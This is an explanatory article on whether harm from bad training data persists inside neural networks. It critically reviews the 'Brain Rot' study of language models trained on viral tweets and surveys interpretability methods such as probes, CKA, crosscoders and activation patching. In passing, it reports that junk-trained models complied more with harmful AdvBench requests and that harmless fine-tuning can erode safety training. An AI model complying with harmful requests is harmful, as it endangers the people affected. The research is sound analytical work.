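# Whether damage from bad training data persists in a neural network's internal representations

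## What it means for damage to be stored in a network

Neural networks, the programs behind chatbots, translation and speech recognition, get their abilities from training data, and bad data can take abilities away. A network that used to answer science questions well may answer them worse after training on junk. Retraining it on good text often restores only part of what was lost. It is disputed whether the rest has vanished from the network's internal workings or is still there, unused. The answer matters to people who build these systems because they usually correct bad results afterwards, which is reasonable only if later training can repair the damage. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this habit "fix it in post", after film crews who leave mistakes for the editors, and want researchers to study how training produces bad behaviour in the first place.

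### Weights, activations and representations

A neural network is a chain of layers that each do simple arithmetic. An input, such as a sentence turned into numbers, enters the first layer. The layer multiplies those numbers by its weights, which are adjustable but stay fixed while the network runs. It then adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result to the next layer. Layer *l* computes *h_l* = *f*(*W_l h_(l−1)*), where *W_l* is that layer's table of weights and *h_l* is its output. (Language models also have steps that mix information between words, but the principle is the same.) The numbers in *h_l* are called activations, and they vary with the input.

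A network's representation of an input at a given layer is the pattern of activations it computes there for that input. The readout is the later computation that turns the representation into an output. The readout can fail even when the representation is sound. For example, a model might complete "The capital of France is" with "Lyon" even though its representation of that text contains everything needed to produce "Paris".

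Training a network means repeatedly running it on examples, measuring the error, and adjusting every weight slightly to reduce that error. The learning rate sets the size of the adjustment. A language model's first and longest training stage is pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. Continual pretraining continues this on new text. Fine-tuning is further training on narrower data, and instruction tuning is fine-tuning on pairs of requests and good answers, so that the model follows instructions instead of merely continuing a text. Bad data can enter at any of these stages, and developers usually try to repair the damage at a later one.

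To tell whether damage is stored in a network, we should ask whether the information behind an ability is still there, and what it would take to get the network to use it again. A change in the weights isn't evidence of damage, because every training step changes them, whether the data are good or bad. Finding changed representations doesn't settle much either. Representational drift, meaning a change between two saved copies of a network in the activations that the same inputs produce, can be harmless. If one layer's activations rotate and the next layer's weights rotate to match, the output doesn't change. The best-known claim of lasting damage, a 2025 study of "brain rot" in language models trained on viral tweets, inferred drift from a failed repair and did not measure representations.

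### Three accounts of a lost ability

On the first account, erasure, bad data overwrite an ability the way a new recording overwrites the old programme on a video cassette. Changing how the network uses its remaining representations won't recover the ability, so the network has to learn it again. Repair should take about as much training as learning the ability did the first time, and it should restore only what the repair data contain.

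Under suppression, the information is still in the network but no longer affects behaviour. In the simplest case, the readout has changed. This is like a library where someone has shuffled the catalogue, so readers can't find books that are still on their shelves. Fixing the catalogue makes every book findable again, including those nobody had asked for. Similarly, a small amount of repair training should quickly restore much of what was lost, including material that the repair data didn't cover.

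The remaining possibility is that bad training adds a structure that competes with the old ability. A French driver who comes home after ten years in England still knows how to drive on the right, but she also has a habit of driving on the left, which takes over when she is tired or the road is empty. More practice at driving on the right may not remove that habit, which could then resurface in situations the practice didn't cover. But if someone could find and remove the added structure in the network, the old ability should return at once, without retraining.

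A failed repair therefore proves little on its own, because it is equally consistent with erasure and with a competing habit that the repair data left unchanged.

Different accounts can also fit the same network at different points in training. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, pretrained a small model on English and French text and then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model almost stopped writing French within the first hundred steps. When they put French back into the training data at that stage, the model immediately wrote French again, which is consistent with suppression. Much later in the fine-tuning, the model's representations no longer separated coherent French from French with the words shuffled, and from then on its ability to relearn French dropped sharply, which looks like erasure or the start of it.

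Evidence for a competing structure comes from Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, who taught a language model with about a billion weights new facts about invented people. Its recall of facts it already had collapsed. They then took the total change that fine-tuning had made to each table of weights and subtracted the single strongest component of it. Most of the lost facts came back without further training, whereas subtracting a random component of the same size did nothing. What the subtraction could not undo was a slower wearing-away of individual facts, so this one network seems to have had both troubles. (One could also file the subtracted component under suppression, since it works by tilting the output towards the new answers. The border between the two accounts is not sharp.)

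### Persistence is relative to a repair

Some repair always works, because a developer can reload a saved copy of the old weights or, with enough money, retrain the network from scratch. Calling damage "permanent" therefore means very little without specifying the kind and amount of repair.

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), a study of methods for making language models forget chosen material, calls forgetting reversible if relearning almost restores the original score and irreversible if a significant drop remains. Accidental damage can be defined in the same way. It persists, relative to a repair method (which data and training settings) and a budget (how many steps or tokens), if the gap left after the repair is larger than the ordinary difference between two training runs.

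That last condition is easy to get wrong. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, had planned to count two models as equivalent if a standard distance between their answers was below 0.03. But models with identical histories, differing only in the random seed used in training, were at least 0.04 apart on average, so the threshold would have counted even these models as different.

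The usual way to put a number on repair is the recovery fraction:

R = (repaired − damaged) / (baseline − damaged)

The baseline is the model's score before the harmful training. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 science questions correctly at baseline, 60 after the harmful training, and 75 after repair. Then R = 15/20 = 0.75, which means repair recovered three quarters of the loss. An R of 0 means repair recovered none of the loss, and R can exceed 1 if the repair data taught the model something new. R is unreliable when the original loss is small. If the score falls from 80 to 78 and climbs back to 79, R is 0.5, but one more correct answer on the final quiz would have made it 1, and one fewer would have made it 0.

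R also doesn't show why a quarter is missing. That quarter may be gone from the network, or it may be intact but masked by a learned behavior that the repair data didn't change.

### Why a baseline is not enough

Further training on almost any data does a model some harm, so comparing the damaged model with the baseline from before the bad training can't isolate the effect of the bad data. Palit and colleagues found that knowledge of old facts collapsed further as they raised the learning rate, which doesn't depend on what the new data contains. Researchers therefore need a control model, which is a copy of the baseline trained in the same way on the same amount of better data.

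Suppose that in the quiz example the control scores 76. Then four of the 20 lost points were the price of further training as such, and 16 belong to the bad data. Now give the control the same repair training as the damaged model, and suppose that lifts it to 82. The recovery of the damaged model, still at 75 after repair, depends heavily on what stands in the place of the baseline:

| Compared with | Score | Share of the gap recovered |
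|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80 | 75% |
| Control before repair | 76 | 94% |
| Control after the same repair | 82 | 68% |

The repaired control is the right comparison because it had the same amount of training and the same repair as the damaged model, and differs only in the data it saw before the repair. Compared with this control, the damaged model still answers seven fewer questions correctly. If a study reports only the baseline, readers can't tell whether its 75% figure is too high or too low.

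### How fast a network relearns

Relearning speed can also reveal what a network has kept when its final score does not. If two networks both fail at a skill, and one regains it in a hundred training steps while the other needs a thousand, the faster one had probably kept some of what it had learned. Psychologists call this savings, and the idea goes back to Hermann Ebbinghaus, who noticed in the nineteenth century that people relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it.

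Adults who were adopted from Korea as small children and grew up in Sweden or the Netherlands have no conscious memory of Korean, yet they pick up its sound contrasts faster than their neighbours do. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, reproduced this situation in speech-recognition networks. They trained a network on German and then switched it abruptly to French. After 4,000 updates on French, its answers no longer showed any knowledge of German. Its accuracy on German had fallen to 25.9%, practically the same as the 25.4% that the German output stage managed on scrambled input.

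When the network learned German again, it reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than a network trained only on French. It also needed 12.8% fewer steps than a control trained on English and then French, so most of the head start came from the earlier German training rather than from having learned any earlier language. Swapping the earliest layers with those of the French-only network reduced the advantage the most, which suggests that the trace of German was in those layers.

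The network still needed about 86% as much training as the French-only network. Something survived in the layers that handle raw sound, but it was far less than an intact command of German hidden by a faulty readout. Relearning speed measures how much is left, which can be only a little.

Faster relearning is evidence that a network kept a fact only if the comparison rules out other causes, such as familiarity with the names, the possible answers or the style of question. Zhou separated these with invented facts such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium". One copy of a small language model learned the facts. A control copy saw the same names and answers equally often, but never together. Another copy learned wrong answers to the same questions. All of them then trained on some 3,000 other new facts, which made the old ones harder to recall. The copy that had learned the facts relearned them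 about 0.7 of an update sooner than the control, a saving of 18% of the nearly four updates that a never-seen fact required. The copy with the wrong answers showed no advantage, so practice with the questions is probably not the explanation, although the wrong answers may have hidden a small benefit. Forgetting was only partial when the relearning test began, so the copy that had learned the facts started slightly ahead. The saving remained after statistical adjustment for this, but the result comes from a single model with 1.5 billion weights.

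Fast relearning is decent evidence that something survived, provided the control is good. Slow relearning is harder to interpret, because erasure, a strong competing learned behavior, or too low a learning rate would each produce it.

### Damage in the network and loss in the data

Bad training data can do harm simply because information has been lost from it. The network is then no worse than the data it was given, just as a working photocopier makes a poor copy from a poor original.

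The best-known example is model collapse, in which successive generations of models train on text written by earlier ones. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, reported that this causes "irreversible defects", with rare cases disappearing first. The main cause is sampling. A sample of *M* items will often miss anything that occurs less than once in *M* items, and when one generation of text lacks something altogether, no later model can learn it from that text. The original text still contains it, though, and in their experiment keeping a random 10% of the original data left only minor degradation. Later work has further weakened the claim of irreversibility. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of collapse across 28 papers and objected that many of the alarming results assume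 developers discard all earlier data after each generation, though they regard the loss of rare cases as a real threat. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, for one standard way of fitting models, accumulating data can avoid collapse under classic assumptions, even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero. It also constructs artificial cases in which those assumptions fail and collapse comes arbitrarily fast. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still describes collapse as "generally considered irreversible" while reporting that accumulating real data mitigates it, which is consistent only if "irreversible" means irreversible without real data. Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues, in *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, saw accuracy drop consistently under continual pretraining when model-written text dominated, and careful selection of that text only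 partly reduced the drop.

*SIGMA* (2026) runs the loop in two ways, which can separate the two kinds of harm. In the first, every generation starts from the same base model, so only the text can get worse. In the second, each generation also inherits the previous generation's weights, so damage can build up inside the network too.

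## Language models trained on viral tweets: the "Brain Rot" study

Using tweets written by people avoids the complication of text that gets worse from one generation to the next, so if a competent model gets worse after training on them, the change must be in the model. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) further trained finished chat models on short viral posts from Twitter (now X), then tried to undo the effect. The models answered science questions less accurately, lost track of information in long texts and complied with more harmful requests. Repair training recovered only part of the loss. The researchers took this to suggest "persistent representational drift rather than format mismatch", meaning that the models had changed internally and not just in how they set out their answers.

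News coverage repeated the claim of lasting harm. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Just like humans, AI can get ‘brain rot’ from low-quality text*, reported for Fortune that the effects "appear to linger", and The Decoder's *Junk data from X makes large language models lose reasoning skills* described "lasting performance declines". Both articles covered the October 2025 version of the paper, *LLMs Can Get “Brain Rot”!*, which the team has since revised. The subtitle now calls the work a pilot study, and a new set of control tweets has changed several results. For example, the main drop in reasoning is now from 72.1 to 57.2, whereas in the earlier version it started from 74.9.

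### The experiment

Xing and colleagues started with a million public posts from 2021 to 2023. (The paper's earlier version dated them to 2010, and The Decoder repeated that date.) They defined junk in two ways. The first definition, M1, uses engagement and length. A tweet is junk if it has fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total, and it belongs to the control set if it has more than 100 tokens and no engagement. The second definition, M2, uses content. GPT-4o-mini, a commercial language model, sorted tweets into high quality and junk, such as clickbait, conspiracy theories and boasts about exotic holidays. Its labels matched human judges' labels 76% of the time.

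Each training set contained 1.22 million tokens, about the length of ten novels, because there were only enough long tweets with no likes to fill a set of that size. The team also mixed junk and control tweets so that junk made up 20, 50 or 80% of the total.

The study used four models: Llama 3 8B from Meta, and Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Qwen3 4B from Alibaba (the number before the B gives the billions of weights). Each copy made three passes over its tweets and then received instruction tuning on 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of requests and answers. Without instruction tuning, a model might fail a test only because it no longer followed instructions after training on tweets. In the main results, the baseline received the same instruction tuning, so that comparison is fair.

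The most informative tests are these:

- ARC-Challenge consists of 1,172 hard multiple-choice questions from school science. The model answers either directly or "with reasoning", meaning that the prompt tells it to think step by step first. (A table in the paper describes ARC as visual puzzles on grids, which is a different benchmark with the same initials.)
- RULER hides pieces of information in long artificial texts, here of 4,096 tokens, and asks the model to find or combine them.
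- AdvBench is a list of harmful instructions. Another model, GPT-4o, rates how far each answer complies, and a higher score means more risk.

### How much the models lost

Under the engagement definition, all four models did worse after junk than after control tweets, but by very different amounts.

| Model | ARC-Challenge with reasoning: baseline / control / junk | RULER: baseline / control / junk |
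|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.2 / 72.1 / 57.2 | 93.9 / 89.7 / 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.1 / 88.0 / 83.5 | 93.3 / 92.9 / 88.6 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 43.3 / 38.1 / 31.4 | 76.8 / 67.8 / 47.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 89.9 / 90.3 / 86.4 | 95.0 / 94.1 / 93.3 |

Llama 3 8B accounts for half of the total difference in reasoning. The two larger Qwen models lost four or five points on reasoning and little on long texts, while the smallest Qwen model lost 20 points on RULER, the long-text test. The paper's main statistic, Hedges' *g*, divides the average difference between junk and control by the spread among the models. It was above 0.3 for reasoning and long texts, which by convention counts as more than trivial, but four models are too few to predict much about a fifth.

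The evidence that the junk caused the extra loss is stronger than that statistic suggests. As the share of junk rose from 0% to 20%, 50%, 80% and 100%, Llama 3 8B's score on ARC-Challenge with reasoning fell from 72.1 to 71.2, 69.3, 64.1 and 57.2. The amount of text and the training procedure were the same each time. On RULER, the score was 89.7 with either 0% or 20% junk, then fell to 80, 79 and 71 at the higher shares.

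Junk defined by content (M2) did less damage. Llama's reasoning score was 67.7 after training on M2 junk alone and 76.6 after training on the high-quality tweets, and the loss disappeared once high-quality tweets made up at least a fifth of the mixture.

The personality results attracted attention because Llama's psychopathy score rose from 2.2 to 75.7 after training on viral tweets. The score comes from a multiple-choice test of how the model would act in everyday situations. It also rose to 39.7 after training on the control tweets, so about half of the increase had nothing to do with virality. After training on viral tweets, the score hardly changed in Qwen2.5 7B and fell from 21.5 to 2.1 in Qwen3 4B, so the increase in Llama isn't a general effect of such tweets.

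Xing and colleagues also trained a much larger model, Llama 3 70B, on pure M1 junk. It lost 2.3 points on the easier ARC questions and about 5 on ARC-Challenge. They conclude that size alone doesn't protect a model, but they didn't train a 70B model on control tweets for comparison. The 8B model lost 1.3 points on ARC-Challenge after training on control tweets, and we don't know how much the 70B model would have lost.

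### Answers without reasoning

The team used GPT-4o-mini to classify the models' wrong answers to the science questions. By far the most common fault was giving an answer without any reasoning, even though the model had been told to reason. In one count, 74.8% of the junk-trained Llama's 501 errors had this fault. The team calls this and related faults "thought-skipping". They counted only wrong answers, so the results don't show how often a model skipped the reasoning and was still right.

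The accuracy scores support the diagnosis of skipped reasoning. Letting the models reason before answering raised the baseline's score on ARC-Challenge by 29.7 points and the control's by 25.9, but the junk-trained model's by only 15.6. Skipped reasoning can't explain the whole gap, though, because the junk-trained Llama was still 4.6 points behind the control when the models answered directly.

To check whether the model had simply learned to write short texts from short tweets, Xing and colleagues selected tweets by length alone and by popularity alone. Reasoning accuracy was 10.0 points lower after training on short tweets than on long ones, and 16.6 points lower after training on popular tweets than on ignored ones. When tweets were selected only for shortness, the model gave a bare answer in 29.8% of its errors, compared with 74.8% when they were both short and popular. Length mattered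 more on the other benchmarks. Selecting for it alone lowered the RULER score by 16.9 points, close to the 18.7-point drop from selecting for both, and did more harm on AdvBench than the combination.

The effect of popularity is odd because the training text doesn't include like counts, so something in the wording of popular tweets must be responsible. The junk tweets were more negative and angrier than the control tweets, and they contained about four times as many first-person pronouns. The control set had more duplicates, so repetition doesn't explain the effect. The authors suggest tone and self-reference as possible causes but don't claim to have isolated the cause.

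### What other text does to the same model

Long, unpopular tweets are an unusual baseline, and about 14% of them were exact duplicates. The revised paper adds two more comparisons for Llama 3 8B, using the same amount of text and the same procedure. One copy of the model was trained on C4, a collection of cleaned text from ordinary web pages, and another was trained on randomly drawn tweets.

| Training text | ARC-Challenge, direct | ARC-Challenge with reasoning | RULER | AdvBench risk |
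|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 47.5 | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Long, ignored tweets (control) | 46.2 | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| C4 web text | 45.2 | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random tweets | 42.3 | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Short, viral tweets (junk) | 41.6 | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Training on clean web text (C4) lowered the model's reasoning accuracy by 10.6 points, more than half of the 20-point drop from training on viral tweets. Much of the apparent brain rot on this measure therefore comes from training a finished chat model on more raw text with these settings. The remaining 9.4 points do seem to be due to the viral tweets, because random tweets were no worse than C4.

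But on RULER, which tests how well a model handles long texts, C4 did little harm, while random tweets did about three quarters as much damage as viral ones. Xing and colleagues take this as a sign that ordinary scraping, where nobody picks out the worst tweets, would also cause the problem. That's fair, but it also means that viral tweets lowered scores by only about five points more than random ones did.

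The damage depended as much on the training settings as on the text. When the learning rate was 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻⁵, training on pure junk lowered the RULER score by 6.3 points from the baseline instead of 22.9, and the score on the easier ARC questions by 0.5 points instead of 7.5. At 10⁻⁴, RULER fell to 11.6 after junk and to 40.3 even after control tweets. The drawback of the lowest rate is that the model also learned less about the text it was training on. Junk was still worse than control tweets at that rate. On ARC-Challenge, the control model improved to 50.4 and the junk-trained model scored 4.1 points lower, nearly the same gap as at 10⁻⁵.

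Most of the harm came in the first pass over the junk data. Llama's RULER score was 72.3 after that pass and 71.0 after two more.

### Attempts at repair

All the repair experiments used Llama 3 8B trained on pure M1 junk. The team first tried methods that don't change the weights. They argued that if the model had merely stopped writing out its reasoning, criticism of its draft answers should restore its accuracy. In the earlier *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, one round of criticism from GPT-4o-mini reversed only 1.1% of the decline, and the team concluded that the damage was not superficial.

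The revised version repeats the test with more rounds of criticism and gets a different result. After six rounds from GPT-4o-mini, the junk-trained model skipped its reasoning about as rarely as the baseline, and much of its decline was reversed. When the model criticised itself instead, it also skipped its reasoning less often, but its error rate rose. Xing and colleagues infer that it had lost the ability to recognise its own mistakes.

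Neither result is strong evidence about what the network still contains. GPT-4o-mini pointed out specific errors of fact and logic, so it may have supplied knowledge that the damaged model lacked. The self-criticism test is more interesting because the model's reasoning came back without its accuracy. But small models can abandon right answers when they criticise themselves, and the baseline had not criticised itself, so an undamaged Llama might have got worse too.

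The team then turned to retraining, with three kinds of data:

- instruction tuning on more of Alpaca, from 5,000 examples up to all 50,000, which amounted to 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk
- continual pretraining on up to 2.4 million tokens of C4, followed by instruction tuning
- continual pretraining on up to 1.2 million tokens of the control tweets, also followed by instruction tuning.

Instruction tuning helped most of the three methods. The best repaired models still fell short of the baseline by 17.3 points on ARC-Challenge with reasoning, 9 on RULER and 17.4 on AdvBench. The paper doesn't report what fraction of each loss was recovered, but it can be calculated if these gaps use the same baselines as the main results. On RULER, for example, the original loss was 93.9 − 71.0 = 22.9 points, so repair would have recovered 22.9 − 9 = 13.9 points, or 61% of the loss.

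| Test | After junk | After best repair | Recovered, against baseline | Against control tweets | Against C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge with reasoning | 57.2 | 59.9 | 14% | 18% | 29% |
| RULER | 71.0 | 84.9 | 61% | 74% | 72% |
| AdvBench risk | 88.8 | 78.8 | 36% | 48% | 74% |

The assumption about the baselines could be wrong. Elsewhere in the paper Llama 3 8B has a RULER baseline of 91.3, which would put the fraction at about 56%.

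The choice of comparison makes a larger difference, especially for safety. Repair undid about a third of the increase in risk when measured against the baseline, but about three quarters when measured against a model trained on clean web text. It would have undone 89% when measured against a model trained on the earlier version's control tweets, which had a risk score of 77.6. Reasoning recovered poorly whichever comparison is used, and the repaired model was still almost seven points worse than a healthy model trained on C4.

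None of these yardsticks is a control model that has gone through the same repair, though, and Xing and colleagues don't report one.

### Can these repairs reach the baseline?

The missing comparison matters because the repair data may also do harm. Training on C4 lowered a healthy Llama's reasoning score from 77.2 to 66.6, so the same kind of text probably wouldn't bring a damaged Llama back to 77.2, even if its knowledge were intact. The control tweets have the same problem, since training on them lowered a healthy model's score to 72.1.

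Training on Alpaca also seems to lower scores, even for a model that wasn't trained on junk. On ARC-Challenge with direct answers, the baseline Llama 3 8B scored 47.5 in the paper's main results, where it had been trained on the 5,000 Alpaca examples, and 53.2 in a separate analysis of instruction tuning, where it apparently hadn't. The junk-trained model scored nearly the same in both places (41.6 and 40.9), so a change in the test probably doesn't explain the baseline's drop of almost six points. Meta had already carefully tuned this model to follow instructions, and Alpaca replaced some of that tuning with something cruder.

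Xing and colleagues don't say whether the baseline in the repair experiment was also trained on the 50,000 examples, and the effect of those examples on a healthy model is unknown. If the baseline didn't receive them, some of the remaining 17.3 points may be a side effect of the repair. The doubt is greatest for AdvBench. Xing and colleagues note earlier research showing that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, so general-purpose examples are a poor tool for restoring it.

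The recovery runs also used little data. The C4 run used 2.4 million tokens, compared with trillions in the original pretraining, and the instruction tuning stopped when Alpaca ran out. The researchers chose general-purpose data because they sensibly wanted to see a broad recovery and not just the effect of practicing for the tests. As a result, nobody tried the most obvious remedy for a model that has stopped reasoning, which is to train it on worked solutions.

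### From failed repair to "representational drift"

The models' representations certainly drifted, as they would have after training on good textbooks. The claim is interesting only if a particular change in the representations caused the loss in performance and remained after the repair. Xing and colleagues had only test scores to infer this from.

The scores for long texts are evidence against erasure. In the separate analysis of instruction tuning, Llama scored 29.6 on RULER straight after the junk and 71.8 after 5,000 Alpaca examples. Judging by the token counts, an Alpaca example averages a little over a hundred tokens, whereas the RULER texts run to 4,096, so the model can't have learned to search long texts from the Alpaca examples. Most of that ability must have been there all along, masked by a failure to follow the question's instructions. Xing and colleagues draw a similar conclusion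 about instruction-following, which is why they tuned every model before testing it. The speed of the loss is also evidence against erasure, because a single pass over ten novels' worth of tweets did nearly all the damage, which resembles the early, reversible loss of French in Luo and colleagues' model.

Results from Qwen3 4B also suggest that the model kept its knowledge of school science. After training on pure junk, it got 51.7% of the easier ARC questions right when answering directly, compared with 75.0% for the control model. With reasoning, however, it still got 86.4% of the harder questions right.

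For Llama's reasoning, the evidence is more mixed. A learned habit of answering immediately would explain why the model gives answers without reasoning. It would also explain why training on Alpaca didn't help, since examples of about a hundred tokens give little practice in reasoning at length. The only alternative explanation in the paper, "format mismatch", is narrower than such a habit. A model can keep its knowledge intact and still tend to skip its reasoning, a habit that six rounds of outside criticism can overcome but generic retraining can't.

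The study's best evidence for deeper damage comes from the direct answers. If the junk data had only made the model worse at following instructions, instruction tuning should have brought it closer to the control. It did on RULER, where the gap between the two shrank from 51.1 points to 19.1. But on ARC the gap grew, from 5.2 to 7.1 points on the Challenge questions and from 6.3 to 7.2 on the easier ones. Xing and colleagues interpret this as an inherent decline in the model's abilities.

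The argument is good, but it rests on small differences. The gap on ARC-Challenge widened by 1.9 points, while a score near 45% on 1,172 questions has a standard error of about 1.5 points from chance alone. The tables give one score per condition and no measure of how much scores would vary between training runs. The junk-trained Llama's score on the easier questions is 70.2 in one table and 72.1 in another. The same gaps appear in the earlier *LLMs Can Get “Brain Rot”!*, so they seem to come from the older control tweets. With the new control tweets, the gaps after instruction tuning are only 4.6 and 5.4 points, and there are no figures from before the tuning to compare them with.

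The remaining gap of about five points is harder to dismiss. The model may have lost some knowledge, or the junk data may have biased the last steps of its computation towards wrong options, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

Xing and colleagues also cite two findings that bear only weakly on this question. The comparison with short tweets shows that brevity isn't the only cause of the damage, but it doesn't show where the damage is or how long it lasts. Xing and colleagues attribute the milder harm at a low learning rate to less representational drift, but this result fits every account equally well, because smaller weight updates change the knowledge, the readout and the habits all less.

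The revised paper is more careful about some of its claims. The earlier version's conclusion called the damage persistent "against large-scale post-hoc tuning" and left open how the tweets cause it. The revised conclusion says that the damage persists "at the scales we tested", although the abstract still suggests representational drift. The team's project page, also titled *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, says more plainly that standard fine-tuning does not easily reverse the decline. The experiments support that claim, at least for reasoning in Llama 3 8B. Testing whether the representations are at fault would require running the same questions through the baseline, the control and the repaired model and comparing their internal representations.

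## How to tell whether a representation has changed, and whether the change does harm

To find out whether the tweets changed how Llama represents science questions, we could run the same questions through the model before and after the training and record the activations at every layer. Nearly all the numbers would differ, so the hard part is working out which differences matter. Some methods show what information the activations contain, and others show whether the model uses it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey these methods in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and caution researchers to think carefully about what they can conclude from finding information in a network.

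### Old probes and fresh probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads one piece of information from a network's activations. Suppose we want to know whether a model distinguishes French from English at layer 12. We collect the layer's activations *h* for a few thousand labelled sentences and fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w·h* + *b* is positive for French and negative for English. Then we test the probe on new sentences. Researchers keep probes this simple so that they can only detect distinctions the network has already computed, and can't compute new ones.

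Reusing the old probe after the model has been trained further tests whether the information is still in the same place and form. Training a fresh probe on the new activations tests whether a probe of this kind can find the information there at all. If the old probe fails and the fresh one succeeds, the information is still there but encoded differently. If both fail, the information may be gone, or it may have moved to another layer or taken a form that a linear probe can't read.

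We can also make the old probe usable again by realigning the activations. We run the same unlabelled sentences through both checkpoints and find the matrix *A* and constant *c* that bring *A h_new* + *c* as close as possible to *h_old*. We then apply the old probe to the converted activations of sentences that weren't used in the fitting. It can succeed on these only if the information is still in the new activations.

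A probe also needs a control test on which it should score no better than chance. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested probes on activations from the neighbouring row of the dataset, but they scored above chance. Neighbouring rows often came from the same document, so their activations held much of the same information. When the test used rows half a dataset away, the probes scored at chance.

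The main limit of probes is that they don't show whether a model uses the information they detect. Dingeto trained small models to keep chosen content readable at one layer, and probes could then read it almost perfectly. But replacing the activations at that layer hardly changed the models' behaviour.

### A rotation in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has only two activations. The first is 2 for a French sentence and −2 for an English one, and the second is 1 for a formal sentence and −1 for a casual one. A probe that classifies a sentence as French whenever the first activation is positive is always right.

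Further training then rotates everything by 90 degrees, so that (*x*, *y*) becomes (−*y*, *x*):

| Sentence | Before | After | Old probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, formal | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | English (wrong) |
| French, casual | (2, −1) | (1, 2) | French (right) |
| English, formal | (−2, 1) | (−1, −2) | English (right) |
| English, casual | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) | French (wrong) |

The old probe still uses the first number, which now carries tone, so it is right half the time, no better than chance. A new probe that uses the second number is always right, so the information has moved and none of it is lost.

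Whether the model gets worse depends on the next layer. If that layer's weights rotated to match, the output is unchanged. Otherwise, the readout now treats tone as language, which is a clear case of suppression.

### Comparing whole representations with CKA

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares everything in a layer at once, without labels. Put the old activations in a table *X* with one row per input and one column per neuron, and the new ones in a table *Y*. Subtract each column's average from it. Linear CKA is then

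CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*YᵀX*‖² / (‖*XᵀX*‖ · ‖*YᵀY*‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries in a table. In effect, CKA measures how alike each pair of inputs is in the old checkpoint, does the same in the new one, and reports how well the two sets of likenesses agree. It runs from 0 to 1.

In the example, *YᵀX* has two nonzero entries, 16 and −4, so the top of the fraction is 16² + 4² = 272. The two terms at the bottom are each √272, so CKA is 1. Rotating or reflecting the activations, or multiplying them all by the same number, never changes CKA. Adding the same constant to every input's activations doesn't change it either, because the averages are subtracted.

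CKA does change when training stretches some directions more than others, though stretching loses nothing. Here are four things that could happen to the two-number layer:

| Change | Old language probe | Fresh language probe | Fresh tone probe | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 90 degrees | 50% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Language set to zero | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0.24 |
| Tone set to zero | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0.97 |
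| Tone made four times larger | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.47 |

The last two rows show that CKA can stay high when a network loses a small but important feature, and can fall after a harmless change of scale. Removing tone entirely barely lowers the score, because tone accounted for little of the variation between sentences. Making tone larger more than halves the score, even though it destroys no information. CKA is therefore an unreliable measure of damage, but it is still useful for finding the layers that changed most, which are the ones to probe first.

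### Finding what training added or removed

With a probe, we have to decide in advance what to look for. Model diffing compares the internals of two related models to find whatever training changed, including things nobody thought to test for.

The simplest way to detect a change is to subtract one model's average activations from the other's. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this for models fine-tuned on narrow material, such as documents that assert false facts. They fed random, unrelated text to the original and fine-tuned models and averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens. When they added this difference to the activations as the model generated text, the model produced text resembling the fine-tuning data in format and general content. So the fine-tuning had left a constant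 shift in the activations, even on unrelated text. They suspected overfitting was the cause, and mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data largely removed the shift.

A trace like this is plausibly an added structure, but it isn't damage in itself. A model fine-tuned on excellent chemistry lessons, for example, might well carry a chemistry trace.

Subtracting averages can't separate several changes that happen together. Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder for that, a small network that rebuilds each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary:

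*h* ≈ *b* + *f₁d₁* + *f₂d₂* + …

The directions *d* are the same for all inputs, while the strengths *f* vary, and nearly all of them are zero for any one input. Many directions correspond to something recognisable, such as French text, and researchers call them features. Researchers can train the dictionary on the baseline and then check which features appear more or less often in the damaged model. But this dictionary would fail if the representation had been rotated, just as an old probe does.

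A crosscoder avoids the problem by training on both models together. It computes one set of feature strengths for each input but gives every feature two directions, one for each model. A feature that has rotated keeps the same strengths but has different directions in the two models. If a feature's direction has almost no length in the new model, training may have erased the feature, and if it has almost no length in the old model, training may have added it.

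The differences a crosscoder finds between models are leads to follow up, because its training penalises the use of many features. This penalty can shrink a feature to nothing in a model that still has it. The features that sparse autoencoders learn can also change with the random seed, which Barez and colleagues list among the method's known failings.

### Patching activations and swapping layers

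Activation patching copies activations from one model into another while the second model runs. To locate a fault, researchers run a question through the baseline model and save its activations at one layer, such as layer 12. They then run the same question through the damaged model, replace its activations at that layer with the saved ones, and let the remaining layers finish. If the answer is now right, the later layers can still use a good representation, so the fault lies at layer 12 or earlier. If the answer is still wrong, the later layers may be faulty, or they may only work with activations that are rotated relative to the baseline's. Realigning the saved activations with the damaged model's before patching helps rule out the second explanation.

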